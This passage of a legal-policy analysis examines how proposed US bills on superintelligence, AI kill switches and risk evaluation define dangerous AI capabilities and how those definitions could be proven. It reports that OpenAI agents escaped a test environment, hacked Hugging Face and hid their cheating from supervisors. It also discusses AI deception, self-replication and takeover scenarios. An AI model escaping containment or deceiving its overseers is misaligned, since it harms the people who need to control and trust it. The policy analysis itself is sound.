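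Two experts could therefore agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether the bill covered it. In *Williams*'s terms, the uncertainty is about what the incriminating fact is, and better benchmarks would not remove it. A court might save the definition by reading it narrowly, but judges who chose between an average adult and a genius as the point of comparison would be writing the law themselves. Congress could set the standard more legitimately by specifying the group of people, the tasks, the margin and the tools that testers may give the system.

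### Whether Astra could overthrow a government

The disempowerment definition is clearer about central cases, since few people would dispute that it covers a system that can bring down the federal government. The sponsors also improved it by dropping "undermining", which might have covered software that spread false stories about an election.

A prosecutor would have to build a case against Astra from lesser abilities. Astra can take over a well-protected simulated network, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The prosecutor could argue that thousands of copies working together might attack banks, power stations and military systems at once.

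The argument that human defenders would prevail is much stronger. AISI's network had no human defenders, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to an assignment. Neither event shows that an AI system could hold power against an army, a police force and millions of people who can unplug computers.

No experiment could settle the matter either. Testers can build a simulated company for a model to attack, but they can't be confident that a simulated country would behave like a real one, and a successful attempt in the real world would come too late to be useful as evidence. They can only test the individual steps, and how much the results prove depends on how many copies run, whether people help them and how alert the defenders are. None of the sponsors' published descriptions specifies these conditions. A prosecutor could almost never prove this capability beyond reasonable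 doubt, but a regulator might still have enough evidence to act if the law required only that a system could reasonably be expected to have it.

### Warning signs that current models may already show

Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests something milder than a ban. The difference matters because some current systems arguably have these capacities, and only a ban would make those systems illegal.

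Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Critics can cite the sponsors' release at the bill's introduction, which claims that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios also reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors.

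Deception is the easiest of these characteristics to prove, but it is a very poor way to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie for a novelist. A narrower wording might cover only a system that deceives its own developer without being asked to, which would exclude the novelist's chatbot and probably still include the agents. Help with weapons design is much closer to the harm the sponsors fear, but much harder to prove, as the laboratory trial showed. "Modify its own functions" could mean anything from saving notes that change a system's later behavior to retraining itself.

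The compute trigger for the pause avoids these definitional problems, but it is very broad. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used nearly four times the threshold, so the pause would stop a company from training a similar model even though such a model was already outdated by 2026.

| Definition | Is it clear what must be present? | Who has to prove it? | Can a developer know before training? | What if no test arrives? |
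|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, description | Partly | The government, though the compute figure decided in practice | Not reliably | The compute figure keeps deciding who reports |
| SB 1047, May 2024 clause | Mostly | The state | Yes, as a forecast | Only the compute figure does any work |
| EU high-impact capabilities | Partly | The Commission for smaller models, the developer above 10^25 operations | Yes for the presumption, otherwise not reliably | The presumption stands |
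| Superintelligence ban, human performance | No | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | Not reliably | Convictions are unlikely, but cautious companies may stop work |
| Superintelligence ban, disempowerment | At the core | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | No | The same |
| Superintelligence bill, pause | Yes | The prosecutor, from records of computation | Yes | The pause may last indefinitely |

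The pause could also continue after a good test exists, because it ends only when the department is fully staffed. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, although one who wanted AI development to resume would have a reason to fill them.

### Thresholds like those in arms control

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, supports a ban but objects to wording it to cover whatever AI might lead to human extinction. The post argues that such a rule could not apply until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it, and that companies would exploit the grey areas, much as multinationals avoid tax without breaking the law. The lawyer would instead hold companies liable regardless of fault and ban specific precursors, such as the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire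 resources on a large scale and deceive systematically.

The opening argument depends on confusing an effect with a capability. A law can apply to a system that could cause extinction before it does so, just as Alabama's liquor law applied to an unopened bottle. The difficulty is proving that a system has the capability, and the lawyer has a strong point here because evidence of a specific precursor can exist before any disaster.

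The post's templates are nuclear rules with precise limits, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These limits are less like a ban than the post suggests. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an informal agreement on exports. The post also cites the zero-yield standard for nuclear tests, but the test-ban treaty does not define a nuclear explosion and has never entered into force.

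The figures work as proxies because inspectors can weigh plutonium, and physics determines roughly how much of it a bomb needs. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for deception. Replication looks easier to measure. Testers could give a model access to rented computers in a closed network and see whether it installs a working copy of itself without help. A success would be about as clear as recovering the password in AISI's simulation, but a failure would again be only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

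### A broad ban with the details left to an agency

The LessWrong post quotes TsviBT, another writer on the forum, who asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are really a problem "when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". The lawyer answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a manslaughter case but not a wrong decision about an AI system that could end civilisation. This reply also supports a broad ban, because if missing one dangerous system would be catastrophic, a legislature may sensibly choose wording that covers too many.

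That choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the current path and supports the bill. Someone with that view would accept losing some harmless systems. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and can see a case for a pause lasting years, but thinks a permanent ban goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

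Congress could write a broad prohibition that describes the danger in general terms, direct the new department to list particular capabilities and tests, and punish only people who build or run a system covered by the published list. American drug law already works this way. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Attorney General's power to temporarily add drugs to the banned list, which made manufacturing them a crime. Since *Loper Bright*, Congress would be wise to expressly grant the department the power to define terms.

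A list would give developers fair notice, but it would lag behind new systems, as Britain's list of drugs did. The requirement for approval before release could fill that gap, because it would apply to a large model even if the department had not listed its capabilities.

### Punishing what AI systems do

Other critics would not regulate by capability at all. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. He would enforce existing laws if an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network or steals intellectual property, and add narrow rules where those laws fall short.

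His proposal makes proof easier, because investigators can look for an actual break-in. But American hacking law generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally gain access to a computer, and such a person would be hard to find if a company's AI agents broke into another firm against their instructions. Congress could fix that by making developers responsible for what their agents do. Even then, the law would apply only after the damage was done, which is acceptable for most frauds and thefts but not for a disaster that no court could remedy.

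Raus mentions the Hugging Face attack and recommends giving businesses better access to defensive technology. Better access would be useful under any of the definitions, and it does not require deciding whether a system is superintelligent.

### What the same test results can support

A definition's weaknesses matter more for some legal uses than for others. Suppose a regulator had only the evidence about Astra that existed in December 2026.

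If the law required a report, a vague definition might be enough, since a developer in doubt could file one at modest cost. An audit is more expensive, but it also produces evidence, for example by testing the model with better tools. Strong results on a few dangerous tasks would be reasonable grounds for ordering an audit, just as the EPA can order tests of a chemical on well-founded suspicion.

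A licence normally requires the developer to show that its system is acceptable. This is a serious problem because a model that fails to show a capability in a test may still have it. A department that demanded proof that a system could not disempower humanity would have to refuse every applicant, including those with harmless models. It could instead accept weaker evidence, such as the model's failure on a published set of tests under conditions meant to help it succeed. Approvals could then expire after a year, so that testers could try again with newer tools.

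In a prosecution, the state again bears the burden of proof, and one-sided tests become more useful. A jury could find beyond reasonable doubt that Astra can take over the kind of network AISI built. If a statute made that capability the crime and described the network, the test would be good enough to prove it, although it might still be unfair to convict a developer who learned the result only after training. But a jury could not infer from that result that Astra exceeds people in most domains or could overthrow a government.

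Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Someone who builds a nuclear bomb knows what it is, but a developer may discover an AI system's abilities months after finishing it. The sponsors' summary refers to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. American courts usually require intent for an attempt, so that wording might protect a developer that didn't expect its model's abilities, but expose a company to prosecution if it had announced it was building superintelligence.

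It would be safer to base a prison sentence on a developer's refusal to obey the department's order to shut down a system. The developer would know about the order, and a prosecutor could prove the refusal without measuring what the system can do.

### Being able to switch a model off

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar design, but its penalties are fines rather than prison. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop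 a model's operations, cut off users and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report certain incidents and preserve records, including the model itself, for investigators.

A company can tell from its accounts whether it has these duties. The capability matters later, when the Department of Homeland Security decides whether a system could cause catastrophic harm. The department could then order a response proportionate to the threat, such as slowing the model down, limiting access to it, or shutting it down completely. This resembles the law on lead in petrol, where officials had to judge an uncertain danger but refiners had to obey a definite limit. Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

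The Alliance for Secure AI, which did not endorse the superintelligence ban, supports this bill. ControlAI supports it too and, according to Raus, also backs British MP Alex Sobel's proposal for a ban in the United Kingdom. People who disagree about prohibiting superintelligence can agree that a developer should be able to turn its system off.

Readiness also needs testing. A company can rehearse a shutdown, but a successful rehearsal with a cooperative model does not show that the switch would work on a model that had copied itself to other computers. It also cannot shut down copies that outsiders have already downloaded. The revenue condition would exempt start-ups, which might be the least prepared for an emergency.

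### Measuring self-improvement before regulating it

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, in Casar's words, halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Another House bill would start with measurement, giving federal evaluators a better view of how far advanced models can conduct AI research and development by themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). A bill from Representative Brad Sherman would develop methods to monitor AI systems for self-preservation, self-replication and the pursuit of their own goals, according to his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*.

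Measurement is a sensible first step for a capability that comes in degrees. A model may write code that engineers check, run experiments that people have chosen, or choose the experiments itself, and a legislature with several years of figures can decide which of these to regulate. But Sherman's list also includes self-awareness and ambition, which nobody can measure until researchers agree on what they would look like in a machine. Measurement also does not stop anything, and if AI systems began to improve one another quickly, the figures might arrive after Congress needed them.

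The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, tries to reduce that danger by combining measurement with a condition for release. Congress Docket summarises it as covering systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, partly because developers would have to disclose essentially everything about a system to a federal evaluation programme before deploying it. The programme would test for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent oversight system based on the results.

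The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, also defines superintelligence, but more narrowly than Sanders and Casar do. A system must exhibit "all of the characteristics" on a list, or be easily modifiable to do so. The list includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, so the definition would exclude a chatbot that excelled at examinations but could not work alone for long. The definition mainly guides what officials study and recommend, while the compute figure determines which developers must disclose. An error in the definition could therefore lead to errors in the Secretary's report, but it would not by itself make anyone criminally liable.
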